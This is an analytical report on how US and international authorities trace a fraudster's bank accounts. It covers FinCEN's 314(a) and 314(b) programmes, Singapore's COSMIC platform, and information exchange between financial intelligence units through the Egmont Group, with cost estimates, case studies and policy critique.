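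Suppose that five of the six accounts in the fraudster's own name are at banks that receive the request, and the sixth is at a payment app that doesn't. If the banks make no mistakes, a request in his name finds five of the ten accounts, while a search for his name in the suspicious activity reports finds three. The earlier search of the reports could also turn up one of his companies and his cousin's account, which would bring the total to seven. The agent could then name that company in the request to check whether it has accounts anywhere else. The agent would still be missing the account at the payment app and the two that belong to his other companies.

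### What the searches cost

FinCEN's official estimate of the work assumes that it sends out only 116 requests a year, which seems far too low. The number of requests it had processed since 2002 rose from 8,125 on 2 September 2025 to 9,091 on 23 June 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). That is 966 requests in less than ten months, or about 1,200 a year.

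According to the notice's footnotes, FinCEN's estimate of 116 requests a year excludes those made on behalf of federal law enforcement, which are the great majority. FinCEN made the estimate under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to calculate how much work their demands for information cause but doesn't apply to requests for federal law enforcement. In 2024 there were 782 of those requests, and 122 from state, local and foreign police and FinCEN itself. The estimate is the average for this second group from 2023 to 2025. It is low partly because the group made only 64 requests in 2023, before its use of the programme grew.

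Federal use has grown as well. Requests from all agencies rose from 460 in fiscal 2021 to 818 in fiscal 2024. FinCEN attributes the increase to its training and promotion, and to an electronic form that replaced paper in mid-2023.

The official estimate of the programme's burden, 44 hours a year for each institution and $67 million in total, leaves out federal requests. FinCEN calculated that these took another 408 hours per institution in 2024 and cost $637 million. They produced about 58,700 matches from 78.6 million searches, or one for every 1,340 searches. Each match therefore cost the private sector almost $11,000, and many of the matches were not accounts. FinCEN's own labour costs for the programme are only about $1.1 million a year.

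These costs depend on how long it takes to search for one name, which FinCEN and the banks dispute. FinCEN now estimates four minutes per subject, with three and a half to search and half a minute to report. It had also proposed four minutes in 2022, but raised the figure to 32 after banks objected. In 2025 it went back to four, reasoning that most institutions have automated the search and that most names produce either no match or a clear one. For its official estimate, it assumed an average of 12,726 institutions and about five subjects per request.

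ICBA, which represents community banks, objected in its *Letter to FinCEN on Its Estimated Time for Information Collection* (2025) that the real burden is far greater than FinCEN estimated. It asked FinCEN to take account of differences in size and technology. FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions* (2025) summarises conflicting views from other commenters. One who described the process at a small community bank called it manageable, while a credit union said its staff may need one to two days to review a request.

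FinCEN replied that the commenters were counting time per request and it was counting per subject, and that their figures were broadly consistent with its own. This isn't convincing for a single request, because five subjects at four minutes each take 20 minutes, not a day. But the credit union may have meant the whole list that arrives every two weeks. An average list in fiscal 2025 would have had about 265 subjects. At four minutes each, they would take nearly 18 hours, or about two working days, which fits what the credit union said.

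The banks have a better argument about false matches. FinCEN assumes that a small share of searches need about two hours of manual review, and it bases that share on how many searches end in a confirmed match. A clerk who spends an hour working out that a customer is not the suspect reports nothing, so the estimate leaves out that hour. One commenter made a similar complaint, and FinCEN replied that the comment didn't include enough data to assess it.

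Manual searching matters to investigators as well as bankers, because a clerk at a small bank who has to check hundreds of names by hand every month will probably miss some. Countries with a central account register avoid most of this work.

### Whether a search should need a warrant

One commenter in 2025 wrote that the government should need a warrant and a justified cause to get 314(a) information. FinCEN said it would keep considering all the comments but did not answer this one directly.

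FinCEN had given a fuller reply in 2010, when commenters worried about sharing matches with foreign, state and local police. It called their concerns "unfounded" because the information is "extremely limited". The requesting agency learns only that a matching account or transaction exists. It supplies the names and social security numbers in the request itself, and it needs separate legal process to see any records. FinCEN added that the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which restricts government access to bank records, has an exception for information that banks report under a federal rule.

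This is a good answer to the fear that police can read anyone's statements, but a weaker one to the demand for a warrant. No judge looks at the evidence before the search. The agency certifies its own suspicion, and the audit suggests that FinCEN's review stops few requests. The legal process that comes afterwards is usually not a warrant either. FinCEN's examples include subpoenas and national security letters, which investigators can use without showing a judge probable cause. The matches can also reveal a good deal about a person, since together they list every bank, broker and casino that person has used in the past year.

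An ordinary warrant wouldn't work well, because investigators would have to name the bank they wanted to search, and they make a 314(a) request to find out which bank that is. But a judge could approve the request, based on the same evidence that the agency now certifies to FinCEN. This would often cause no delay, because many requests already wait days for the next posting.

A warrant requirement would stop some searches, though, because a warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard than reasonable suspicion. An agency that hopes to find its evidence in the bank records may not be able to meet that standard yet. Congress could instead keep the reasonable suspicion standard and have a judge check that the agency meets it. That would give subjects some protection without hindering investigators much. The courts could probably handle the work, since there are about 1,200 requests a year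 nationwide.

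## Section 314(b): banks asking each other

A search of suspicious activity reports and a 314(a) request would together find seven of the fraudster's ten accounts. They would miss his payment app account and two accounts that belong to his companies. Money moves between his accounts, so the banks that hold the known ones may have clues to the others. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects registered banks from liability when they share information with each other. Police can't make a 314(b) request, so they usually benefit only if one bank chooses to ask, another chooses to answer, and one of them reports what it learned.

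### How banks share information

To take part, a bank registers on a secure FinCEN website and names at least one contact. Processing a registration takes two business days, according to FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020). Casinos, brokers, insurers, money services businesses and other firms that must run an anti-money-laundering programme can register too.

Before the bank shares anything, it must take reasonable steps to check that the other institution is also registered, such as looking it up on FinCEN's list of participants. An employee can then phone or write to the other institution. The bank needs only a reasonable basis to believe that the information relates to possible money laundering or terrorism. It doesn't need proof of a crime, or even a firm conclusion that the activity is suspicious.

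The bank that receives the information can use it only to identify and report suspected crime, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. It must keep the information secure and confidential. The two banks can discuss the facts behind a suspicious activity report but can't reveal that one exists, unless they are filing it together.

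A bank that follows these rules is protected from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer, as McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains. This secrecy is useful when the suspicion is right, but an innocent customer could lose accounts at both banks without ever learning why. Sharing can also clear people, because a bank that learns more about an odd payment may decide there is nothing to report.

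### Following money from bank to bank

Suppose the fraudster's first company has an account at bank A, which has already reported it. The company pays $40,000 to his second company at bank B, which sends $38,000 to his third company at bank C. Bank A's records show which account at bank B received the money, but not who controls that account or where the money went next.

An employee at bank A finds bank B on FinCEN's list, calls its contact person and explains the suspicion. Bank B can refuse to discuss it. If it agrees, it can tell bank A that a hired director opened the account and that most of the money went to an account at bank C. Bank A can then ask bank C who uses that account and where the money went from there, and bank C can also refuse to answer.

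If bank A includes the accounts at banks B and C in a new report, investigators know about nine of the ten accounts, all but the one at the payment app. If bank B isn't registered or doesn't reply, bank A can still report the account that received its customer's payment, which brings the total to eight, but it can't know that bank C is involved. Investigators could find that out by subpoenaing bank B, once they have read the report and decided that the account is worth pursuing.

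The more banks a trail passes through, the more likely it is that one of them won't answer. If each bank has an 80 percent chance of answering, independently of the others, the chance that all of them answer is 64 percent for two banks and 33 percent for five. The delays also add up. If each bank takes three working days to reply, a trail through five banks takes three weeks to follow, while the fraudster can move the money again in minutes.

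Banks can form an association whose members all share information with each other, instead of making these requests one at a time. FinCEN allows a company that isn't a financial institution to run the association, so a compliance firm could set up a system in which bank C sees bank A's warning about the fraudster without waiting for bank B to pass it on. Bank C would still need a way to recognise that the warning applied to its own customer.

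### The June 2026 guidance

Many banks were reluctant to use 314(b) for fraud because they weren't sure the law protected them, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. On 12 June 2026, FinCEN replaced its 2020 fact sheet with one that tells banks they may share information about suspected fraud. Banks must still register, and many of the older limits remain.

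FinCEN's argument depends on how US law defines money laundering. The crime generally involves the proceeds of certain other crimes, called specified unlawful activities, which include mail, wire, bank and securities fraud. A bank that suspects one of these crimes therefore has grounds to suspect money laundering too. It doesn't have to identify which funds are the proceeds, so if four strangers pay a new company and the money leaves the same evening, the bank can call other banks before it traces each victim's money.

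FinCEN also confirmed that banks can share information while a transaction is happening, by phone, in writing or through an electronic platform. Bank A could warn bank B while the $40,000 was still there, and bank B could decide whether to let the next payment through. Sidley's *Beyond AML* explains why this matters: money can pass through several accounts before one bank finishes its internal review.

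The guidance also allows a bank to share information even if it has no reason to think that the recipient has a customer, account or transaction connected to that information. Bank A could send the names of the fraudster's companies and hired directors to every registered bank in its region. If bank C received the list, it might find the third company's account even though bank B had never replied.

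The guidance changes less than its reception suggests. In 2020 FinCEN had already listed fraud among the crimes that can lead to money laundering, told banks they needn't identify specific proceeds, and given video footage and IP addresses as examples of what they could share. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* calls the expansion significant but notes that the underlying law is the same. The guidance may mainly affect cautious compliance departments, which now have explicit written permission to share information they were afraid to share.

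Bank examiners could have a larger effect. The FDIC sent the banks it supervises a letter about the guidance on 9 July 2026, and Sidley's lawyers think examiners may start asking whether a bank's sharing policies are too narrow. McDermott's lawyers think it is unclear whether examiners will expect banks to use 314(b) against fraud. If examiners start asking, a bank that ignores other banks' requests will have a reason to answer them, even though the law doesn't require it to.

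### Linking accounts by device

When the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the guidance, it gave examples of what banks can share, including IP addresses, security camera video, and cases where several accounts have the same or similar identifying information. Sidley's list also includes device identification numbers, device locations, alerts from a bank's monitoring software, and decisions to open or close accounts.

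Device and login data can link accounts held under different names. A 314(a) request in the fraudster's name would miss the accounts of his cousin and his companies. But suppose he runs them all from one laptop. Bank A records the laptop's device number when he logs in to the first company's account, and sends the number to the other banks. Bank C finds the same number in its login records for the third company's account. The two companies have different directors and addresses, but the same person seems to be using both accounts.

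Other details can support the match. If bank C's records show the director logging in from Ohio and, ten minutes later, from Romania, someone else may be using the director's password. Video of cash withdrawals may let employees at two banks recognise the same man using cards in different names.

None of this proves who controls an account. Everyone in an office or apartment building may share an IP address, and a bookkeeper may log in to the accounts of 30 unrelated businesses from one computer. Banks also use different software to create device numbers, so the same device can have different numbers at different banks. A careful criminal can use a separate phone for each account and send each phone's traffic through a different address. Device data is therefore best at finding the accounts of people who reuse equipment, whether from carelessness or because keeping a separate device for each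 account is too much trouble.

### Whether the protection would hold up in court

Daniel Stipano, a lawyer at Davis Polk who spent more than 30 years at a federal bank regulator, told American Banker that the law protects banks that share information about suspected money laundering and terrorism, not fraud itself. No court has decided whether FinCEN is right to include fraud. Stipano added that customers can sue even when the protection applies, so a bank may have to pay lawyers to win a case. Because FinCEN's position is only guidance, a later administration could rewrite it.

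Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN who now works at an advisory firm, was more confident. Das acknowledged that guidance isn't binding the way a law is, but thought FinCEN had stated clearly that fraud is covered and given its legal reasons. Das said banks have "fewer reasons not to participate" now that they have an explicit list of what they can share. The Bank Policy Institute also welcomed the guidance, but still asked Congress and other agencies to remove the legal uncertainty.

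FinCEN's reasoning seems strong for the fraudster's accounts. Stolen money has already passed through them, and sending it through three companies looks like an attempt to hide where it came from. Banks also have a good deal of room because the protection covers activities that "may involve possible terrorist activity or money laundering", according to the fact sheet quoted in RegReport's *FinCEN updates guidance on banks’ USA PATRIOT Act info sharing with others* (2026).

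The reasoning is weaker when a fraud hasn't produced any money. If someone applies for an account with a stolen identity and the bank turns them down, the bank has good reason to suspect fraud but less reason to suspect money laundering. If it then sends the applicant's details to 50 other banks, a judge might decide that the law doesn't protect it. Warnings like this are some of the most useful for finding accounts, because the same applicant may have opened an account at one of those banks.

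Even a small legal risk can discourage bank B from answering, because it does the work and might be sued, while the benefit goes mostly to bank A, the victims and the police. Congress could largely remove this risk by adding suspected fraud to the law.

### How many institutions take part

FinCEN counted more than 6,100 institutions registered for 314(b) in fiscal 2024, and FinCEN (2026) counted more than 7,200 in fiscal 2025. The 2025 figure is a little over half the number of institutions in the 314(a) programme that year (13,887), but this doesn't show that half of the 314(a) recipients have registered to share. Some firms may be in only one programme, because FinCEN chooses which firms receive 314(a) requests, while firms volunteer for 314(b).

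Being registered doesn't mean that a bank shares much. FinCEN asks banks to mention in a suspicious activity report when 314(b) sharing contributed to it:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | over 6,100 | over 7,200 |
| Institutions that mentioned 314(b) in a report | 1,693 | over 1,690 |
| Reports that mentioned 314(b) | 48,223 | over 65,480 |
| Terrorism-related reports that mentioned it | 62 | over 80 |

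The number of registered institutions rose by about 18 percent, but the number that mentioned 314(b) in a report hardly changed, and in fiscal 2025 fewer than a quarter of registered institutions mentioned it. The number of reports mentioning 314(b) rose by 36 percent, so about the same number of institutions were using the programme more, or at least mentioning it more often. Even after that increase, only about 1.4 percent of all suspicious activity reports mentioned it.

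These figures understate how much banks share. Mentioning 314(b) in a report is optional, and a bank that answers a question but files no report isn't counted. Some small banks may have registered as a precaution and never had anything to ask. Fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025, so the figures can't show whether the new guidance has had any effect.

FinCEN's yearly figures don't include how long banks take to answer or how many requests get no answer. Both would be better measures of the programme's usefulness than the number of members. If 90 percent of requests get an answer the same day, banks could follow the money through several accounts before the fraudster abandons them, but if half get no answer, banks will usually lose track of it after a bank or two. FinCEN could find out by asking a sample of banks to log their requests for a few months.

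Which banks take part also matters. If the unregistered institutions are mostly small credit unions, a bank can probably ask about the great majority of accounts. But a fraudster who knows that a small bank isn't registered could send the money through it.

### Sharing across borders

A US bank may also want to ask about money that has gone abroad. On 5 September 2025, FinCEN issued guidance on sharing information across borders. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, FinCEN's main point was that neither the Bank Secrecy Act nor FinCEN's rules prohibit this sharing, as long as the bank doesn't reveal a suspicious activity report. FinCEN gave examples of information that typically wouldn't reveal one.

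A US bank can tell a foreign bank that a payment looks suspicious, but it could still be sued for doing so. Section 314(b) protects the US bank only if the foreign bank counts as a financial institution under the US rules, which includes being required by US law to run an anti-money-laundering programme. The US bank must also check that the recipient is registered. Many foreign banks, including some that belong to the same group as a US bank, won't meet these conditions.

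Other laws may still restrict sharing, including US federal and state privacy laws and the laws of the foreign country. The foreign bank has to consider its own secrecy rules before it answers. If bank C were in another country, bank A could lawfully send it a warning but receive no information in return.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers also say the 2025 guidance appeared to limit cross-border sharing to threats from money laundering, terrorist financing and other illicit finance, while the 2026 fact sheet explicitly includes suspected fraud. A bank with only a suspicion of fraud may therefore feel safer sharing it at home than abroad.

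### Singapore's COSMIC platform

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched the COSMIC data-sharing platform on 1 April 2024. It developed COSMIC with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered, which are still the only members. All six are major banks, but MAS supervises 155 banks, so money can easily move to one outside the group.

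A US bank decides for itself whether it has a reasonable basis to share a customer's information. In Singapore, a bank can share it only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows objectively defined red flags (MAS, 2024). The customer must also meet set thresholds, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026). These conditions prevent a bank from sharing information on an employee's hunch, but they also prevent it from sharing a well-founded suspicion about a customer who falls just short of the thresholds.

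The platform covers three risks: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and financing of weapons of mass destruction. The fraudster's shell companies could qualify under the first, but his cousin's personal account might not. This gap is large because scams are the country's main money-laundering threat and often rely on people who lend out their accounts.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) published COSMIC's first-year results in its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). The banks filed 461 additional reports of suspicious transactions, involving S$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion). They closed 1,152 suspicious accounts and put another 91 customers under closer monitoring. *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) reports that the platform also led to the discovery of two suspicious networks.

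These results are encouraging, especially since sharing is still voluntary. The additional reports are a more useful measure than the American count, which includes reports that banks would have filed without sharing. But the published results don't show how quickly the banks answered each other, how many requests they ignored, or how many of the closed accounts belonged to innocent customers. Closing an account also doesn't map the fraudster's network. After losing an account, he may move to a bank outside the platform, where the six members can't see him.

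FATF recommended expanding the platform, and the government has said it will add other major banks and allow sharing in significant cases. MAS had planned from the start to make some sharing mandatory in a later phase, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*. Banks could then no longer end a trail by choosing not to share, at least in the cases the requirement covered.

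Fintech News Singapore reported in August 2026 that the expansion will also cover more types of crime and that MAS aims to finish it within two years. MAS does not want to encourage banks to drop customers merely because they look risky. If 40 banks instead of six can see a mistaken warning, a wrongly suspected company may struggle to open an account anywhere.

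## The Egmont Group: asking other countries

At best, the American channels would find nine of the fraudster's ten accounts, and they mostly don't reach accounts abroad. On 1 March one of his companies sent $9,000 to a foreign account. If he controls that account too, he has at least eleven. FinCEN generally can't make a foreign bank search its records, but it can ask the FIU in that bank's country to look. The Egmont Group, the international association of FIUs, sets the rules for these requests and runs the network that carries them. It had 186 members in July 2026, according to its *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026).

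### One request, step by step

Suppose the $9,000 went to a bank in Portugal, and an FBI agent finds the American bank's report on 1 June. The agent asks FinCEN for help, and FinCEN writes to the Portuguese FIU.

The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (revised July 2025) sets out the rules for the request. FinCEN has to describe the case, say what it wants the information for, and state the potential link with Portugal, which here is the payment. The request should be specific and no broader than the case needs. If FinCEN wants ten years of records, it has to justify going back that far.

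*Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a practical guide for FIUs from the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC, adds that the request should contain names, identifiers and transaction details. It also tells FIUs to work out whether the answer is likely to help before they send a request, rather than sending one for every suspicious report with a foreign element.

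FinCEN sends the request over the Egmont Secure Web, a private network for FIUs that dates from 1997. Egmont launched a new version in 2023, which it manages itself.

The Portuguese FIU then searches for the fraudster as it would in a domestic case. Under the Principles, it should share everything it could obtain in such a case, which may include suspicious transaction reports, police records and information it requests from banks. FinCEN's search is therefore only as complete as a Portuguese search would be. An FIU without access to a central account register may find only the accounts that someone has reported and those at banks it thinks to ask.

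The Portuguese FIU's reply must specify who may see the information. FinCEN can't pass it to the FBI without Portugal's consent, but if FinCEN named the FBI in its request and Portugal doesn't explicitly refuse, FinCEN may assume that Portugal agrees. If the FBI later wants to share the information with state police, or use it for a purpose that Portugal didn't approve, FinCEN has to ask again.

Even with consent, the FBI has only intelligence. To get the Portuguese bank's records as trial evidence, prosecutors will usually need mutual legal assistance, the formal process in which one country asks another for evidence under a treaty. According to the guide, this can be slow and doesn't always work.

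### Thirty business days

The Principles are binding on Egmont's members, but an FIU is only "encouraged" to send at least an interim, partial or negative response within 30 business days of receiving a request. For a request that arrives on 1 June, that period ends on 13 July, assuming no holidays, which is 134 days after the $9,000 left the United States. The Portuguese FIU could meet the target by writing that it was still looking. The Principles set no deadline for the full answer.

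FinCEN can mark the request as urgent if it explains why and consents in advance to the necessary sharing. Portugal should then do its best to answer by the date FinCEN proposes. If the two FIUs disagree about the urgency, they should discuss it. FIUs should also avoid urgent requests for information that the police have already asked for through another channel, because two offices would then do the same work.

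Speed matters most when stolen money has just been moved, and the Egmont Group has a separate rapid response programme for recovering it. Its chair has said that early action makes recovery significantly more likely.

The ordinary process is particularly slow when money crosses several borders. If the money went from the Portuguese account to one in Dubai and then to one in Hong Kong, FinCEN would learn of each country only from the previous country's answer. Three requests in a row, at 30 business days each, take 18 weeks. This assumes that every FIU sends a useful answer by the target date, not just a note that it is still searching.

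### Why an FIU can't ask the whole world

Asking every country at once would avoid this delay, but Egmont's rules don't allow it. FinCEN does something similar within the United States with a 314(a) request, which goes to institutions whether or not anything connects the suspect to them.

An FIU that sends the same request to several others must explain the link to those countries. It shouldn't use a large distribution list unless it can justify the link to every recipient. FinCEN would therefore need a reason to connect the fraudster with each of the 185 other members' jurisdictions before asking them all to search for his name. It doesn't have those reasons, because it is trying to find out where he banks, and an account in Mauritius, for example, may be his only connection with that country.

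The Principles require only a "potential" link to the country and don't list what counts as one. A payment would surely count, and a passport, a company registration or a business partner who lives there probably would too. Investigators can often find such a link for a person who has lived and traded under one name. Finding one is much harder when the suspect opens accounts online with other people's documents and never visits the country.

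The rule is sensible because it helps keep FIUs from being overloaded. If each of the 186 members sent just ten names a year to all the others, every FIU would receive 1,850 requests, and most of its searches would find nothing. The FIUs that answered Egmont's survey for 2024 sent an average of about 163 requests each, so each FIU would have roughly eleven times as much work, and urgent requests would have to wait in the same queue.

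A worldwide search would also reveal to 185 other FIUs that a person is under suspicion. Some of those FIUs might leak the name, or work for a government that wants to harm that person. The link requirement protects people from this, but it also makes the fraudster's account in Mauritius harder to find.

### What the 2024 totals leave out

The Egmont Group's annual report gives the following figures for 2024. They come from a survey that 139 of the 182 members answered, so the true totals are probably higher.

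| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Requests from one member to another | 22,625 |
| Spontaneous disclosures to foreign FIUs and other foreign authorities | 106,736 |
| Suspicious activity and transaction reports received by FIUs | 22.6 million |

A spontaneous disclosure is information that an FIU sends abroad without being asked. If a Portuguese bank reports the fraudster's account, for example, the Portuguese FIU can tell FinCEN. FIUs sent almost five spontaneous disclosures for every request. These disclosures can reveal an account in a country that FinCEN had no reason to ask about, but they depend on a bank noticing something. The sender may not know whether the recipient will find the information useful, and the Principles don't require a reply.

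Requests are rare, at about one for every 1,000 suspicious reports, and they don't seem to have become more common. In 2017 the network carried 22,538 exchanges among 164 members, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange*. If "exchanges" then meant what "requests" means now, use barely grew over the next seven years, even though membership did. But the two figures may count different things, and the number of FIUs that answer the survey varies from year to year.

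None of these totals measures how quickly FIUs answer. The count of 22,625 requests would be the same whether every FIU answered within a week or half the requests got no answer. The totals also don't show how many people or companies the FIUs searched for, because a single request may concern one company or more than 50 people and companies.

Egmont would need to publish how long FIUs take to send a complete answer and what share of requests never get one. Figures for each country would be better still, since an average could hide a few FIUs that hardly ever reply. The secure network presumably records when each message is sent, so the main difficulty may be that members don't want to embarrass each other. The Egmont Group's *International cooperation is central to effective financial intelligence* describes a growing recognition that quality and operational impact matter more than volume,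 but the figures Egmont publishes are still mostly about volume.

### The Philippine scam compound

Egmont gives an annual award for the best case, and the winning entries are among the few detailed public accounts of how FIUs work together. The Philippine FIU, the Anti-Money Laundering Council (AMLC), won the 2024 award. Its case began on 13 March 2024, when police raided an online gaming company in a compound behind a town hall near Manila and freed 630 people. Trafficked workers said the company had made them pose as romantic partners online and talk victims into fake cryptocurrency investments.

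Suspicion soon fell on the town's mayor, who owned half of the company that owned the compound. The AMLC examined the accounts of the mayor, the mayor's relatives and related businesses. It used reports that banks had already filed, and identity and ownership documents that banks and the companies regulator held. The gaming company and another firm had given email addresses and contact persons that led back to the mayor. A search for the mayor's name alone could have missed both firms.

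Three of the landowning company's four other founders were foreigners, which gave the AMLC grounds to ask particular countries about them. It sent requests over the Egmont Secure Web for transactions, travel histories and property. The case file names the FIUs of Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore (the Suspicious Transaction Reporting Office). One foreign FIU replied that two of the subjects had convictions from a large money-laundering case and that a third was reportedly a fugitive. A European FIU found that one of them had bought assets worth about €2.6 million in Cyprus.

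In July 2024, about four months after the raid, the AMLC obtained a court order freezing bank accounts, property and vehicles. By January 2025 the Department of Justice had approved 62 counts of money laundering against the mayor and 31 others.

The headline result is about 5 billion pesos ($86.9 million) in assets, but only a small part of that was money in transit:

| Asset | Pesos | Share of total |
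|---|---|---|
| The compound | 3.9 billion | 78% |
| Other real estate | 899 million | 18% |
| Vehicles and a helicopter | 116.4 million | 2% |
| Cash | 91.7 million | 2% |

The police had found the compound by raiding it. The foreign FIUs' most tangible contribution was the property in Cyprus, which the table doesn't seem to include. The AMLC couldn't seize it through the Egmont network, so it had to ask for mutual legal assistance. The replies about the suspects' identities and convictions may have helped the prosecutors more than the property did, though that is hard to measure.

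Banks had reported about 2.06 billion pesos in large cash and cheque transactions since 2006. Some of this was probably the same money moving between the mayor's own accounts, but the total is still far larger than the 91.7 million pesos in cash that the authorities froze. The reported sums rose from 133 million pesos in 2018 to 347 million in 2019, five years before the raid. The FIU had much of the relevant data, but nothing in the published history suggests that anyone examined the mayor's accounts until the police had searched the compound.

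Egmont's description of the case doesn't give the number of bank accounts or the dates on which the foreign FIUs received and answered the requests, so we can't tell how complete the search was or how much of the four months the AMLC spent waiting. The AMLC was still waiting for several international partners when it wrote up the case, at least ten months after the raid. The case won a prize, so the average case has presumably gone worse.

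India's FIU, a finalist for the same award, investigated an unauthorised currency-trading business whose network covered eight countries. Indian investigators analysed statements from about 1,000 accounts, including those of shell companies with dummy directors. Seven foreign FIUs replied to India's requests and helped identify the people who benefited.

The authorities froze or restrained assets worth about $194 million, about a quarter of them abroad. That is a much better result for foreign assets than in the Philippine case, but the total is only roughly 3 percent of the suspected proceeds, which came to about $6 billion over five years. We also can't tell whether seven replies is a good response rate without knowing how many FIUs India asked.

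More recent cases involve even more accounts. India was runner-up for the 2026 award with a fraud investigation that covered more than 5,000 mule accounts and about $101 million (Suryamurthy, 2026, *India Cracks US$101 Million Laundering*). Taiwan's FIU won with a case about an international laundering network linked to scams. With thousands of accounts, investigators can't write a separate request about each one and wait six weeks for an answer.

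### Faster answers inside the EU

EU countries have agreed to much tighter deadlines among themselves. Under Directive 2024/1640, an FIU must answer another EU country's FIU within five working days if it already has the information or can look it up directly in a database or register. It can take up to ten working days in exceptional cases. For an exceptional and urgent request, it normally has one working day. Member states have until 10 July 2027 to put these rules into national law.

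If the French FIU asked Portugal about the fraudster, it could therefore expect an answer in a week, while FinCEN could expect an interim answer in six weeks. The directive's five-day limit doesn't apply when the answer requires more than a database search, such as when the Portuguese FIU has to write to a bank and wait for statements. But an FIU can look up where someone banks, at least where a central register covers those banks.

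EU FIUs also have a secure network, FIU.net, with a tool for finding out which country to ask. Each FIU converts the names in its files into a coded filter and shares it with the others. A French analyst can compare the fraudster's details with Portugal's filter without seeing the names behind it, and Portugal doesn't have to do anything. A hit suggests that the Portuguese FIU has a file on him, but different people can produce the same code, so the analyst then sends an ordinary request to confirm.

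This avoids much of the problem with mass requests. The analyst can check many countries at once, and a hit supplies the link that justifies a request. The tool reveals little about people who don't match, and FIUs with no information on the person don't have to spend time on the search. But it compares names in FIUs' files, not in banks' customer records. The fraudster could have five accounts in Portugal and still not produce a hit, if no Portuguese bank has reported him and he isn't in the Portuguese FIU's data for some other reason.

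Egmont is developing a matching system for its own network. The annual report says it will make exchanges more efficient by digitising and automating them, but doesn't explain how the matching will work. In July 2025 the heads of FIUs endorsed improvements to the network for analysis across countries. A system like the EU's, but with 186 members, could do more to find unknown accounts than a shorter deadline would, because FinCEN would no longer have to guess where to send its requests. It would also be harder to build, because EU countries share data protection law and a court that can enforce it, while Egmont's members include governments that don't trust each other.

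On 23 October 2026 the Egmont Group published an announcement in its *News and Events* titled "Reaching New Speed in FIU-to-FIU Information Sharing". Egmont's annual totals do not include reply times for earlier years, so outsiders have no baseline for judging how much faster the exchanges have become.

Egmont's next strategic plan, which members are now preparing, may bring a larger change. It could require FIUs to exchange information more systematically, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. Automatic matching for all FIUs would matter a great deal, but more spontaneous disclosures might only lengthen their queues of reports to read.

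### Refusals and weak partners

An FIU can't refuse a request from FinCEN on the grounds that the case also involves tax, that its banks have a duty of secrecy, or that FinCEN is a different type of agency. It also can't refuse on the grounds that its own police are already investigating the fraudster, unless helping would impede their investigation.

It can refuse if FinCEN can't protect the information or has a record of not helping in return, but it must give reasons. It can also answer but forbid FinCEN to pass the answer on to anyone, including the FBI agent who asked, for instance because doing so could damage a criminal investigation or would be clearly disproportionate to someone's legitimate interests.

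Reciprocity, the rule on helping in return, gives FIUs a reason to answer each other, but it is hard on poor countries. The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC define reciprocity as both the practice of sharing similar information and the capacity to do so. An FIU with four analysts and no access to bank records may be willing to help but lack the capacity. If other FIUs stop answering its requests, its country becomes a better place to hide money.

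Capacity varies even within Europe. An Egmont review of its second European group, which has 23 members, found that many were only moderately effective at international cooperation, according to AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group’s horizontal analysis*. The reasons included limited capacity and bank reports of uneven quality. FIUs with good computer systems and close ties to other agencies did better. The guide offers sensible but modest advice for ordinary obstacles: standard templates, machine translation, and someone on duty around the clock for urgent cases.

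An FIU may also find the account but be unable to stop the money, because many FIUs lack the power to freeze assets or suspend transactions. Others have that power only at certain institutions. Nineteen reported that they could suspend transactions at financial institutions that had already filed a report of suspicious activity. This seriously limits help to foreign FIUs, which may ask about an account that no local bank has found suspicious. The Principles encourage FIUs to check what a partner can do before asking it to freeze anything.

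Egmont can investigate a member that breaks the rules. In 2024–25 it reviewed two formal complaints and concluded that the FIUs involved, which its annual report doesn't name, had not complied with some of its requirements. It planned to give them action plans. The process may improve those FIUs over time, but it won't help an investigator who needs an answer this month.

### Colombia's suspension

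In September 2024 Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, read on national television from a confidential document that Colombia's FIU had obtained through Egmont. The document suggested that the previous government had paid an Israeli company $11 million in cash for Pegasus, a phone-spying program, according to ABC News' *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report*. Petro argued that the confidentiality restriction didn't apply to him because he no longer maintained diplomatic relations with Israel, according to The Rage's *Colombia Implicates Financial Intelligence Unit In Pegasus Scandal*.

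Egmont cut off the Colombian FIU's access to the secure network. In *Statement by the Chair of the Egmont Group on FIU Colombia*, Franków-Jaśkiewicz (2024) cited the unauthorised disclosure of another member's information and said FIUs must stay free of political interference.

Petro's decision has some merit, because the public has a strong interest in knowing if a government secretly bought spyware with cash. Rules that let the sending country veto publication can protect officials as well as investigations. But Petro's argument would let any government publish intelligence from a country it had fallen out with. An FIU that expected this would send less, or nothing, which would mostly hurt investigations unrelated to spyware. Petro could instead have had the Colombian FIU ask for consent, and taken the dispute to Egmont if the sending country refused.

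The suspension hindered other countries. If the fraudster's money had gone to Bogotá instead of Portugal, FinCEN couldn't have used the secure network to ask about it. The Colombian FIU continued its domestic work, answering 382 requests for database searches in the first half of 2026, about half of them from the national police, according to UIAF's *Informe de gestión 2026* (2026).

Egmont had suspended members before. It suspended Nigeria's FIU in 2017 for repeatedly failing to keep shared intelligence confidential, and El Salvador's in 2018 over a lack of independence, according to Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine*. Both FIUs later returned to the group.

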